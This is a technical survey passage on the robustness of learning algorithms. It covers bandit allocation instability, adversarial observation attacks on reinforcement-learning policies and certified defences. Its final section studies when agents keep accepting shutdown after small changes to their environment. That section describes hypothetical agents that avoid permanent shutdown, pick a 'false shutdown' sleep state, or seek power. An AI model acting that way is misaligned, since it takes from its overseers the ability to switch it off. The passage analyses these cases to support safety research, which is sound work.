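Thompson sampling and other algorithms with low average regret have a separate weakness when one option is clearly best. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible for a given set of means, in proportion to ln T. They proved that for many kinds of reward the probability of a large regret falls very slowly:

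P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x,

for x from a small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation describes the power of x and ignores smaller factors. In an experiment with a million rounds, the expected regret might be a few dozen, but the chance that it exceeds 10,000 would be of the order of one in 10,000. If regret followed a normal distribution with a similar mean and variance, such a loss would be practically impossible.

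The most likely cause is bad luck at the start. The best option gives poor rewards the first few times it is tried, so the algorithm underestimates its value and rarely tries it again. The other options give typical rewards throughout, so their results don't reveal the mistake.

Making very large regret less likely requires a much smaller increase in regret than making allocation more even. If the algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the probability that regret exceeds x falls from the order of 1/x to 1/x^(1+b). With b = 1, expected regret roughly doubles, while the chance of regret above 10,000 falls from the order of one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. Reducing allocation variability by a factor of ten can require ten times the worst-case regret.

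*Adaptive Variance Inflation in Thompson Sampling* (Zhu and Simchi-Levi, 2025) presents an algorithm whose inflation factor depends on the option and the round. Its regret is worst-case optimal and has a fast-decaying tail, so very large regret is rare. Chen and Lu's theorem implies that an algorithm with such low regret must still divide its picks very unevenly between some nearly equal options, so its allocation is unstable even though very large regret is rare.

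Fan and Glynn also found that small errors in the assumed noise can greatly increase regret. Suppose a developer designs an algorithm for normally distributed rewards with variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². The tail of the regret distribution then becomes 1/x^(σ²/σ₀²). If the true variance is twice the assumed one, expected regret grows roughly like √T instead of ln T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 compared with 14. The result applies to Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm for known families of reward distributions.

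A bandit algorithm that assumes the right variance can still perform badly if successive rewards are correlated. If each reward from an option has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, regret under KL-UCB over T rounds grows at least roughly like T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is a million. The algorithm treats a run of bad results as many independent pieces of evidence when it is closer to one. Extra exploration gives some protection against both ignored correlation and a wrong variance.

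### Beliefs that never settle

A bandit algorithm can also learn by choosing between complete models of its environment. In this form of Thompson sampling, the algorithm draws one model at random, weighted by each model's current estimated probability, and picks the option that is best under that model. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analysed the case where none of the models is right.

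Suppose a shop earns an average of 5 a week at a low price and 4 at a high price, with a variance of 1. The algorithm considers two models. Model A predicts 8 at the low price and 4 at the high one, while model B predicts 5 and 8. Whenever the algorithm relies on A, it charges the low price and earns about 5, as B predicts. It then switches to B, charges the high price and earns about 4, as A predicts. Each model overestimates earnings at the price it leads the algorithm to charge, so using it produces evidence against it.

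Dai and colleagues call this the self-defeating case, and prove that the beliefs keep fluctuating however much data arrives, but the long-run averages settle. In this example, the evidence balances when the shop charges the low price 64% of the time, so it loses an average of 0.36 a week compared with always charging the low price. The counts therefore satisfy Lai and Wei's condition even though the price never stops changing. A test that measures only how often the algorithm picks each option would miss the instability.

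Other wrong models have the opposite effect. If model A predicts 5 and 3 while model B predicts 2 and 4, each price produces evidence for the model that recommends it. The algorithm eventually settles on one price, but which one depends on luck. Two shops in identical markets could charge different prices permanently, and the one with the high price would lose 1 a week. Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming. In a third case, one model fits better at both prices and the algorithm always settles on that model, although the price it recommends may still be wrong.

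Contextual bandits, which also use information about each person, can be unstable too. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that standard algorithms such as LinUCB, which assumes that expected rewards are a linear function of a person's characteristics, may never stabilise if that assumption is wrong. Later estimates can then be invalid, and repeating the experiment may not reproduce the result. The paper identifies policies that remain stable without a correct model, including some whose probabilities change smoothly with the estimates.

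### Who is harmed

On a content platform, the options are people's work. If two equally good creators compete for visitors and every split is equally likely, one of them gets less than a tenth of the traffic in 20% of runs. Each gets half on average over many runs, but each creator experiences only one. Chen and Lu expect such swings to seem unfair, and to make creators put in less effort or leave. The platform may not see the problem in its figures, because visitors are equally satisfied with either creator.

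In a clinical trial, uneven allocation between equally good treatments does not make participants worse off on average. It can harm later patients if analysts use ordinary confidence intervals and wrongly conclude that one treatment is better, or that a useful one does not work. Participants are at risk when the treatments differ, because a few early failures can make the algorithm abandon the better treatment for most of the trial.

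The safest approach is to plan the analysis before the experiment starts. Statisticians have developed intervals that remain valid without Lai and Wei's condition, but these are often much wider. An analyst who receives data from an unstable algorithm may have to accept the wider intervals or give up on a question they could have answered with a different design.

### Designing an adaptive experiment that others can analyse

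An experiment run mainly to measure a treatment effect may not need a bandit algorithm. *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (Sengupta, Khamaru and colleagues, 2026) studies designs that adjust each person's probability of treatment as the experiment proceeds, usually to keep the groups balanced. As in the text-message experiment, the analyst weights each person's outcome by the inverse of the probability of the assignment they received.

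Let pᵢ be the probability that person i gets the treatment, given everything that happened before. A design has strong stability if pᵢ converges to a fixed number between 0 and 1. It has weak stability if only the averages of 1/pᵢ and 1/(1 − pᵢ) converge to fixed numbers. Sengupta and colleagues prove that either condition makes the estimated effect approximately normal in large experiments, provided that outcomes are bounded and pᵢ stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1.

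Wei's adaptive coin has strong stability. It sets the probability of treatment equal to the share of people so far who did not get it, so if 60 of the first 100 people got the treatment, the next person has a 40% chance. Efron's biased coin assigns the next person to the smaller group with a fixed probability, such as 2/3. The treatment probability then keeps switching between 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 and never converges, but the averages of the inverse probabilities converge, so the design has weak stability. The resulting confidence intervals tend to be too wide when the treatment affects people differently, which is a safer error than being too narrow. Estimating the width under weak stability also requires further assumptions.

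An ordinary bandit algorithm does not fit this theory when one option is clearly worse, because that option's probability approaches zero. A person assigned to that option with probability 0.001 would count 1,000 times in the weighted average. Setting a minimum probability for every option prevents this but makes regret grow in proportion to T.

Researchers can check a planned design by simulation before anyone takes part. The procedure below combines the measures Yan and Zhong used with those the other results show are needed.

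1. Choose several sets of true means. Include one in which all options are equal, one in which several tie for best, one with a gap near 1/√T and one with a clear gap.
2. Simulate the whole experiment several thousand times for each set, at the planned length and at shorter and longer ones.
3. Record how often the algorithm picks each option. Report the standard deviation and the most uneven splits, as well as the average.
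4. Record the assignment probabilities, and check that they stay away from 0 and 1 and that the averages of their inverses are similar in every run.
5. Apply the planned analysis to each run. Measure how often the 95% intervals contain the true mean, how far the standardised errors are from a normal distribution, and how often a test finds a difference between equal options.
6. Record the highest regrets as well as the average.
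7. Repeat the simulations with noisier rewards, correlated rewards and a wrong outcome model.

With 5,000 runs, the estimated coverage of a 95% interval has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect most serious failures. Detecting rare disasters takes many more runs, since an event with a probability of one in 10,000 would probably not occur in 5,000. If the simulations reveal a problem, the researchers can add exploration, inflate the variance or fix the probabilities in advance, then rerun the simulations to see how much regret the change adds.

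## Control policies given slightly wrong observations

A controller acts on sensor readings, which are never exact. To study the effects of these errors, researchers use reinforcement learning to train policies that play video games or move simulated robots. They then keep the trained policy fixed and slightly alter its observations at each step, without directly changing the game or robot. They usually measure the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. This tests input robustness over a sequence of decisions in which each action affects what the policy observes next.

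The first experiments found very little robustness. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games. Changing the brightness of each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. Perturbations designed for one policy also harmed other policies for the same game, though usually less, so an attacker does not need access to the policy being attacked.

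### Why small changes add up

Suppose a policy computes a score from d inputs,

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,

and an attacker can change each input by at most ε. The attacker does the most damage by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one, or the reverse. This shifts the score by

ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The sum of absolute weights is the score's Lipschitz bound when the largest change to any single input serves as the distance.

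An Atari policy typically receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the attacker can shift the score by 0.28. If each input instead rises or falls by 0.001 with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.0017. With equal-sized weights, the attacker's shift is √d times the standard deviation of the random shift, which is 168 times for the Atari policy and twice for a policy with four inputs.

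Neural networks are often close enough to linear over small changes in input for this method to work. The attacker calculates how much the network's output changes with each input and uses those slopes as the weights.

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) tested two policies on Cartpole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. As expected, the policy that used the last five observations (20 numbers) was much more vulnerable than the one that used only the latest observation (four numbers). This is only weak support for the general argument, because it compares two networks on one task.

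### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an attacker to the Markov decision process. In each state s, the attacker may replace the true observation with any observation ŝ from a set B(s). The policy chooses its action from π(a | ŝ), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. In most experiments, B(s) contains every observation in which each number is within ε of its true value.

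For a fixed policy, the value under the worst possible attacker satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · Ṽ(s′) ].

The attacker therefore has its own decision process, in which the actions are false observations and the aim is to minimise the policy's reward. This means researchers can train attackers with reinforcement learning too.

Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, because a higher worst-case value in one state can require a lower one in another. They also give a three-state example in which the attacker can make the ordinary optimal policy choose the wrong action every time. A policy that acts at random does better because false observations don't affect it.

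The loss from an attack does have an upper limit,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2 · r_max / (1 − γ)² · D,

where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. D is the most that an allowed change of observation can alter the probability of any set of actions. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, supplied this constant, correcting a slightly smaller one in the 2020 paper.

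The square in the formula reflects how errors compound. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter for roughly 100 steps. If an attack changes the action with probability D at each step, it changes about 100 · D actions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, each changed action could reduce the total reward by up to 200, which gives a bound of 20,000 · D. Since the total loss cannot exceed 200, the bound is informative only if D is below 0.01. In many tasks, errors do less damage. A walking robot that stumbles may recover within a few steps, although one that falls loses all its later rewards.

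### Training against perturbations

Zhang and colleagues found that the simplest version of an obvious remedy, attacking the policy during training, did more harm than good. They had more success penalizing the policy's sensitivity. For each state the policy visits, the penalty measures how much an allowed change of observation could alter the action probabilities, which is the quantity D in the bound. The table shows average rewards for two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid.

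| Robot and training | No perturbation | Random noise | Strongest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 733 |
| Hopper, attacks on half the steps | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Hopper, penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid, ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid, attacks on half the steps | 234 | 240 | 98 |
| Humanoid, penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for such failures. If the attacks during training are too strong, the task becomes practically unsolvable and the policy has nothing to learn from. If they are too weak, the policy doesn't learn to be robust.

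The penalty also worked in the game Pong. Changing each pixel by at most one grey level out of 255 lowered an ordinary policy's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum, while a policy trained with the penalty still scored 21.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes how early defences failed against later, stronger attacks, and how researchers then began to alternate between training a policy and training an attacker against it. Andam and colleagues tested each of their policies against 2,328 attackers with different settings, which took about 1,400 processor-hours per policy. For each robot, the table compares the 2020 penalty method, retrained for this study, with the best of three new methods.

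| Robot | 2020 penalty, no attack | 2020 penalty, worst attack | Best new method, no attack | Best new method, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

The best policies of 2026 lose about 4% of their reward under attack on one robot, 17% on another and 43% on the third. Robustness is now achievable in some control tasks, but a method that works for one robot may not work as well for another.

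The new methods adjust the weight of the penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance. In two of them, the developer sets the share of the reward that an attack may destroy. The weight rises when an estimated bound on the loss exceeds that share, and falls otherwise. A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results. A stricter tolerance could make the policy less robust. One version's reward under attack on HalfCheetah fell from 4,680 to 888 when the tolerance was 10%. The training procedure drops some terms of the bound and estimates others, so the loss under attack may still exceed the stated tolerance.

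Each figure in the second table describes one trained policy, which Andam and colleagues picked for its performance under attack after trying many training settings. As with the text-message policies, picking the winner tends to exaggerate its performance. The figures also do not show whether retraining with a new random seed would produce an equally robust policy. Zhang and colleagues checked this for their penalty by training at least 15 policies per robot. Most were more robust than the ordinary policies, but their rewards under attack varied considerably.

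### Certificates from random noise

Attacks can reveal a weakness, but even 2,328 failed attacks do not prove that no successful one exists. A certificate proves this within stated limits. Randomised smoothing provides certificates for any decision rule. It applies the rule to many copies of the input, each with different normally distributed noise added, and takes the most common decision.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the most common and second most common decisions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the smoothed decision stays the same if the change to the input has a Euclidean length below

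R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

The proof works because moving the input by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap. A decision that covered 90% of the old cloud must therefore still cover much of the new one. In the worst case, its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which is 75% at r = 0.3 and 50% at r = 0.64, where the other decision can become equally likely. Proving a larger radius would require more information about the rule than the two decisions' probabilities at the original input.

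The radius is small compared with the noise. A change with a length of 0.64, spread evenly over an 84 × 84 frame, alters each pixel by 0.0076, or about two grey levels. The noise that provides this protection has a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel, half the range from black to white.

### When the attacker reacts

This certificate does not carry over directly to a sequence of decisions. An attacker can infer something about the noise in one observation from the policy's action and use it to choose the next perturbation. The perturbed observations then no longer follow the normal distribution with a shifted centre that the proof requires.

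Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds even against such an attacker. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh noise to each observation once and certifies the total reward instead of every action. Let p be the probability that the smoothed policy reaches a certain total reward without an attack, and let B be the Euclidean length of all the perturbations in the episode taken together. Under any attack within that budget, the probability is at least

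Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof shows that, in the worst case, an attacker who adapts can do no more harm than one who uses the whole budget to change a single number in the first observation.

In Cartpole, the policy earns one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. Suppose a smoothed policy reaches 200 in 99% of episodes without an attack. If B equals σ, it still reaches 200 in at least 91% of episodes, so its average score is at least 181. If B is twice σ, the guarantee falls to 63% of episodes and an average score of 125.

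A certificate for the total reward can hold even if some actions change. In Pong, the action matters much more when the ball is near the paddle than when it is far away. If a certificate for individual actions fails at even one step, we can infer little from it about the total reward.

Kumar and colleagues calculated certificates with 95% confidence from 10,000 episodes per policy in Cartpole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In Cartpole and one-point Pong, the average reward guaranteed for smoothed policies was higher than what undefended policies scored under attack. The smoothed policies did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The guarantees may have been lower than necessary, but smoothed policies are also hard to attack, so the attack may have been weak.

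The method failed for a full game of Pong, in which the first player to score 21 points wins. To perturb each of 21 rounds as strongly as a single round, an attacker needs a total budget √21, or about 4.6, times as large. If B/σ is 0.5 for one round, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time without an attack is guaranteed to succeed at least 87% of the time under attack. For 21 rounds, B/σ is 2.3 and the guarantee drops to 26%. More noise would restore the guarantee, but the policy could no longer play well. The certificate has to hold even if one perturbation ruins every later reward, whereas each round of Pong is nearly independent of the previous ones.

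Later methods give better guarantees. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average reward directly and obtains higher guarantees for large budgets, especially in Freeway. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, changed the training instead. They trained policies to maximise roughly

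E[X] + (β/2) · Var[X],

where X is the total reward and β is negative, so that variable rewards count against a policy. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified reward, particularly for large perturbations. Too much lowered it, because the policies became overly cautious.

### The cost in ordinary performance

A robust policy often gets less reward when it is not under attack. In the study by Andam and colleagues, the most robust policy's reward without an attack was 13% to 26% below the highest for the same robot. But robustness does not always reduce this reward. The 2020 penalty raised the humanoid's reward without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624.

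Smoothing can cause a larger loss of reward. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports that earlier smoothed policies had notably low rewards without an attack and improved rewards little or not at all under attack. It presents two training methods that perform better in both cases. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between the certified reward and the size of the perturbation covered by the certificate, and presents a training method that reduces this trade-off.

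Defences that process a trained policy's observations can do more damage than the attacks. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence in a lunar landing task and a motorway driving task. The table shows results for one type of attack and two training algorithms, SAC and the deep Q-network (DQN). Values are averaged over several attack strengths, and a value of 1 means the same reward as without attack or defence.

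| Policy | No defence | Averaging the last three observations | Replacing suspicious observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, SAC | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| Landing, DQN | 0.85 | 0.87 | −2.02 |
| Driving, SAC | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Driving, DQN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Averaging recent observations was the most reliable defence in the landing task, but it nearly halved the reward of a driving policy that the attack had not harmed. Another driving policy scored 1.00 under every attack and defence, but a policy that ignored the road would get the same score. The driving results may also look too favourable, because Mohan and colleagues used simpler attacks than the learned ones in the robot study.

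### Errors in a learned simulator

A policy can also fail because it learned from a faulty model. To avoid experimenting on the real system, companies sometimes train a simulator on past records and train a policy inside it. Suppose two shipping options are truly worth 1.00 and 0.98. If the simulator underestimates the first by 2% and overestimates the second by 1%, the second appears better, and the policy learns to choose the worse option even if its observations are perfect.

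*Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in two stages. In the first, a separate model gives more weight to the actions for which the simulator's predictions are worst, and the simulator trains to reduce those weighted errors. In the second, the policy trains on groups of slightly perturbed states, and actions that do better than the group's average become more likely. Cao and colleagues compare actions with the average because training against the worst case can make a policy avoid every risky option, including those worth the risk.

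Sim2Act was tested on supply-chain records, with a score that adds profit and on-time delivery, each on a scale from 0 to 1. On the largest dataset, perturbations lowered its score from 1.123 to 1.122, while the score of the earlier method it builds on fell from 1.103 to 1.034. In the worst 5% of cases under perturbation, Sim2Act averaged 0.61 and the earlier method averaged 0.53.

These results do not show robustness to false observations as Zhang and colleagues define it. Sim2Act defines robustness by comparing the predicted reward in a state with that in a perturbed state, so the true state changes along with the observation. The definition also relies on the simulator's predictions, so a policy could count as robust even if the simulator is wrong about both states. The first stage looks for large errors, but small ones can also reverse a ranking, as errors of 1% and 2% did in the shipping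 example.

### Attackers and real sensors

Real sensor errors rarely resemble a worst-case attack. In the 2020 tests, random noise lowered the ordinary hopper's reward by 8%, while the strongest attack lowered it by 77%, although both could change each observed number by the same amount. A policy that fails under attack may therefore work for years with an ordinary sensor. The attack results are directly relevant to systems whose sensor signals someone could tamper with.

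Real errors can also be worse than the tests allow. A satellite navigation receiver with a poor signal may be wrong by a large distance, in the same direction, for minutes. Lasting errors use up the budget of an episode certificate quickly. If each of Cartpole's four readings is wrong by 0.05 for 200 steps, B is 0.05 · √800, or 1.41. With σ = 0.5, the policy that reached 200 points in 99% of episodes is then guaranteed to do so in only 31%. An error of 0.01 would leave the guarantee at 96%.

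The limits in most tests are also crude. They use the same ε for every reading, even though some sensors are more accurate than others, and they are defined as distances between numbers, which do not describe other kinds of change, such as a reworded text input.

Still, a certificate covers every error within its limits, whatever the cause, including combinations that no engineer thought to test, while a good result with recorded sensor errors covers only errors like those in the recordings. Developers need both kinds of evidence, and a plan for errors outside the limits. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) presents such a plan for small drones that have to keep a safe distance from each other, adding a safety filter that operates during flight, to supplement or replace robust training.

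*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) models the sensor rather than an attack, using the probability of each reading in each true state. It looks for the largest change in those probabilities that keeps the policy's loss within a chosen limit. Namkoong and colleagues define stability under a changing population in the same way. An engineer can compare the largest tolerable change with the sensor's measured error rates.

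## Accepting shutdown when the environment differs slightly from the model

A certificate for total reward does not guarantee that people can still switch a system off. An agent that accepts shutdown in tests may stop doing so in a slightly different environment, even if it earns almost the same reward there. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study when this can happen in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*. They slightly change the environment's rewards, transition probabilities or states, and measure either how long the agent takes to shut down or the probability that it ever does.

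### Shutdown as the property to preserve

Gunter and colleagues want to rule out AI systems that seek power. Under nearly every definition of power-seeking, an agent that seeks power will avoid shutdown, because it has no power if it cannot act. An agent that seeks power in other ways but accepts shutdown could still cause damage, though probably not for long, since people would switch it off once they noticed. It would also have no reason to hide its aims just to keep running.

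Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will tend to seek power. The instrumental convergence thesis is roughly the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for expecting power-seeking needs a strong version of this thesis, and that no leading defence establishes a version that strong. The stability question does not depend on this dispute, because it starts from an agent known to accept shutdown.

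Gunter and colleagues model shutdown by marking some states of a Markov decision process as safe. An agent that enters a safe state can never leave the safe set. The modeller decides what counts as safe, such as the agent having switched itself off or handed control to people for the rest of the run. The definition can also require, for example, that the agent shut down without first creating other agents elsewhere. If rewards are negative before shutdown and zero after it, the best policy is to shut down at once, but such an agent does no useful work. The model also covers agents that work first and shut down later.

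### Measuring the distance between two environments

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Swapping one for the other would not change an agent's future rewards. This relation is too strict for estimated probabilities, since a difference of one in a million can make two states no longer bisimilar. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) replaced it with a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and grows gradually as states become less alike.

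The distance compares immediate rewards and then the states that follow. For the second part, imagine each set of transition probabilities as piles of sand, one pile per state, with a total weight of 1. The transport distance W is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the weight moved times the distance it travels. For a state s₁ in one environment and s₂ in another, a common version of the full definition is

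d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of { (1 − γ) · |R₁(s₁, a) − R₂(s₂, a)| + γ · W(P₁(· | s₁, a), P₂(· | s₂, a)) },

where γ is the discount factor. The distance d also appears inside W, as the distance that the sand travels. A computer can solve the equation by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. To compare whole environments, Gunter and colleagues match every state with its closest counterpart in the other environment and take the largest of these distances. The environments need not have the same number of states.

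Suppose an agent is either on or off. While on, it can press its off switch, which earns 1, or wait, which earns nothing. Being off is permanent and earns nothing. In environment A the switch always works, and in environment B it fails 2% of the time, leaving the agent on. Let γ = 0.9, and let x be the distance between "off" in A and "on" in B. Pressing earns 0 in one and 1 in the other, and 2% of the probability has to move from "off" to "on", so

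x = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.02 · x,

which gives x = 0.102. The two "on" states earn equal rewards, so their distance is only 0.9 · 0.02 · 0.102 = 0.0018. The two "off" states have distance zero, so the distance between the environments is 0.0018. Dividing it by 1 − γ gives a limit on how much the best achievable value can differ, here 0.018. The best values are in fact 1 in A and 1.018 in B, where a failed press lets the agent press again.

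### The result for near-optimal policies

A policy is ε-optimal if its value is less than ε below the best possible value from every state. Gunter and colleagues call an environment (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts. They prove that for any such environment there is a δ > 0 such that every environment less than δ away from it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that its safe states are all more than √δ away from its other states.

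The proof has five steps.

1. Merge bisimilar states in the original environment into groups. This does not change the longest average time to shutdown.
2. Choose δ much smaller than the distance between any two groups. Each state in the new environment then matches exactly one group.
3. Take an ε/2-optimal policy in the new environment and copy its actions to the original one. Because values in the two environments are close, the copy is ε-optimal there, so it shuts down within N steps on average.
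4. Compare the probabilities of moving between groups. Different groups are more than √δ apart, so moving an amount m of probability from one to another costs at least m√δ. The total cost is at most about δ, so m is at most about √δ.
5. Add up the probabilities that the agent is still running after 0, 1, 2 and more steps, which gives the average time to shutdown. If δ is small enough, this sum changes by less than one step.

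In environment A, every policy within 0.05 of the best presses the switch at least 65% of the time and shuts down within about 1.5 steps on average, so A is (2, 0.05)-safe. In B, every policy within 0.025 of the best shuts down within about 1.3 steps, well below the theorem's bound of three steps.

The guarantee covers every near-optimal policy, so it would still hold if refitting produced a different one. To rely on it, the developer must know the reward function and show that the agent is nearly optimal for it. Gunter and colleagues consider this achievable in restricted settings such as chess, but extremely unlikely for real-world goals. The theorem also gives no protection if training has led the agent to pursue an objective other than the one its developers specified.

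### Ties between shutting down and continuing

A small change to environment A shows why the theorem requires every near-optimal policy to shut down. If waiting earns r per step instead of nothing, waiting forever is worth r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r. Pressing the switch is worth 1, so the two are tied at r = 0.1.

| Reward for waiting | Best policy | Time to shutdown | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | Press at once | 1 step | 1.00 |
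| 0.101 | Wait forever | Never | 1.01 |

The distance between these two environments is only 0.002, and moving r closer to 0.1 on both sides makes it arbitrarily small. Xu (2025) proves more generally in *The Policy Cliff* that changing the reward by at most ε changes the value of each action by at most ε/(1 − γ). But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the best policy from one to the other. The policy changes continuously wherever the best action is unique and stays unique under small changes.

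A policy could switch between near-tied sepsis treatments without much harm to the patient, if their true values really were close. Here the two actions earn nearly equal reward, but only one shuts the agent down. The theorem excludes an exact tie, because waiting forever would then be an optimal policy that never shuts down. At r = 0.099, waiting forever loses only 0.01, so the environment is safe only for ε below 0.01, and δ cannot exceed 0.001.

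One remedy is to reward randomness. Xu analyses a bonus of α times the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and proves that the probability of any set of actions then changes by at most the change in reward divided by 2α(1 − γ). With α = 0.1, and if the bonus continues after shutdown, the agent's chance of pressing the switch falls only from about 50.5% to 49.5% as r rises from 0.099 to 0.101. But the bonus also makes the agent less reliable when shutdown is clearly better, and it still waits 19% of the time when waiting earns nothing. If the bonus instead ended at shutdown, it would reward the agent for staying on, lowering the chance of pressing at r = 0.1 from 50% to 17%.

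A developer can also avoid a near-tie between accepting and rejecting shutdown by rewarding acceptance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) trained agents in a grid world where they could accept or reject a shutdown signal. Its method gave an agent the same predicted future reward for either choice, plus a bonus of 8 for accepting. With a discount factor of zero, the agent had no reason to plan ahead for the bonus. Only this configuration, of those tested, behaved as intended. Because the gap is 8, errors in the agent's two estimates cannot reverse its choice if each error is below 4.

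### False shutdown

Gunter and colleagues give an example in which they add a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which the agent has a small probability of returning to work. They compare this with "playing dead", which researchers have seen in simulated organisms in evolution experiments. Every route to true shutdown leads to the false state instead, so no policy can shut down for good. The example involves no tie between stopping and carrying on. The altered environment has removed the option of permanent shutdown, which is not quite the same as an agent resisting shutdown.

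A single state with one action is enough to show the discontinuity. Suppose an agent that is off wakes up with probability p at each step, and soon switches off again. With p = 0.001 it stays off for 1,000 steps on average, but it always wakes eventually. The probability of permanent shutdown is therefore 0 for every positive p, but 1 when p = 0. The distance between the p = 0.001 and p = 0 cases is still tiny, because with γ = 0.9 a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes a similar jump in undiscounted reward when a change of policy alters which states the agent keeps returning to.

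With one more action, the agent can choose a false shutdown even when a real one is available. Suppose it has two buttons, each giving a reward of 1. In the original environment, both switch it off permanently, so every policy is safe. In the altered environment, the second button only puts it to sleep, and it wakes with probability 0.001 per step and can press again. Sleep is then worth 1.008 and shutdown is worth 1, so the best policy always chooses sleep and never shuts down permanently. The two environments are only 0.0009 apart. The theorem's separation condition excludes this case because the sleep state is 0.0009 away from "off", far less than the required √0.0009 = 0.03.

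### Policies that act on text embeddings

Language models are not usually nearly optimal for any known reward function. For these models, Gunter and colleagues study the probability that one fixed policy eventually reaches a safe state. Each state consists of an embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input inside the model) and facts about the world that the model cannot see. The actions are the tokens (pieces of text) the model can produce. The definition allows a small chance of failure because a language model gives almost any output some tiny probability.

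Similar environments must then meet two requirements. Corresponding inputs need nearby embeddings, and the world must respond to the same output in nearly the same way. The second matters because a command can look identical to the model in a sandbox and on a live server but have different consequences. The size of a change is

½ · |S| · b · (total distance the embeddings move) + (total change in transition probabilities),

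where |S| is the number of states and b limits how fast the action probabilities change as an embedding moves. Choosing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities can satisfy such a limit, but always choosing the most probable token cannot, because the choice jumps at a tie.

For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

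|S_safe| · T · (1 + T), with T = 1/(1 − λ).

Here |S_safe| is the number of safe states, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. With a single running state, λ is the probability that the agent stays on for another step, and T is the average time to shutdown. With one safe state, the multiplier is 110 if T is 10 and 10,100 if T is 100.

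The proof combines the policy and the environment into one transition matrix, bounds how much each entry can change, and adds up the effect over routes of every length. A sufficiently small change leaves every positive probability positive, so it cannot remove an existing route to shutdown, though it can open a new one. Any sudden change in safety is therefore an increase. A larger change can remove a route. For example, an agent that shuts down with probability 0.001 per step is certain to shut down eventually, but it never will if the change reduces that probability to zero.

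The bound is too weak for realistic models. With only 1,000 states, b = 1 and a multiplier of 110, keeping the loss of safety below 10 percentage points would require the average embedding to move by less than two billionths, even if no transition probability changed. A language model can receive far more than 1,000 different inputs.

### When nobody knows the distance

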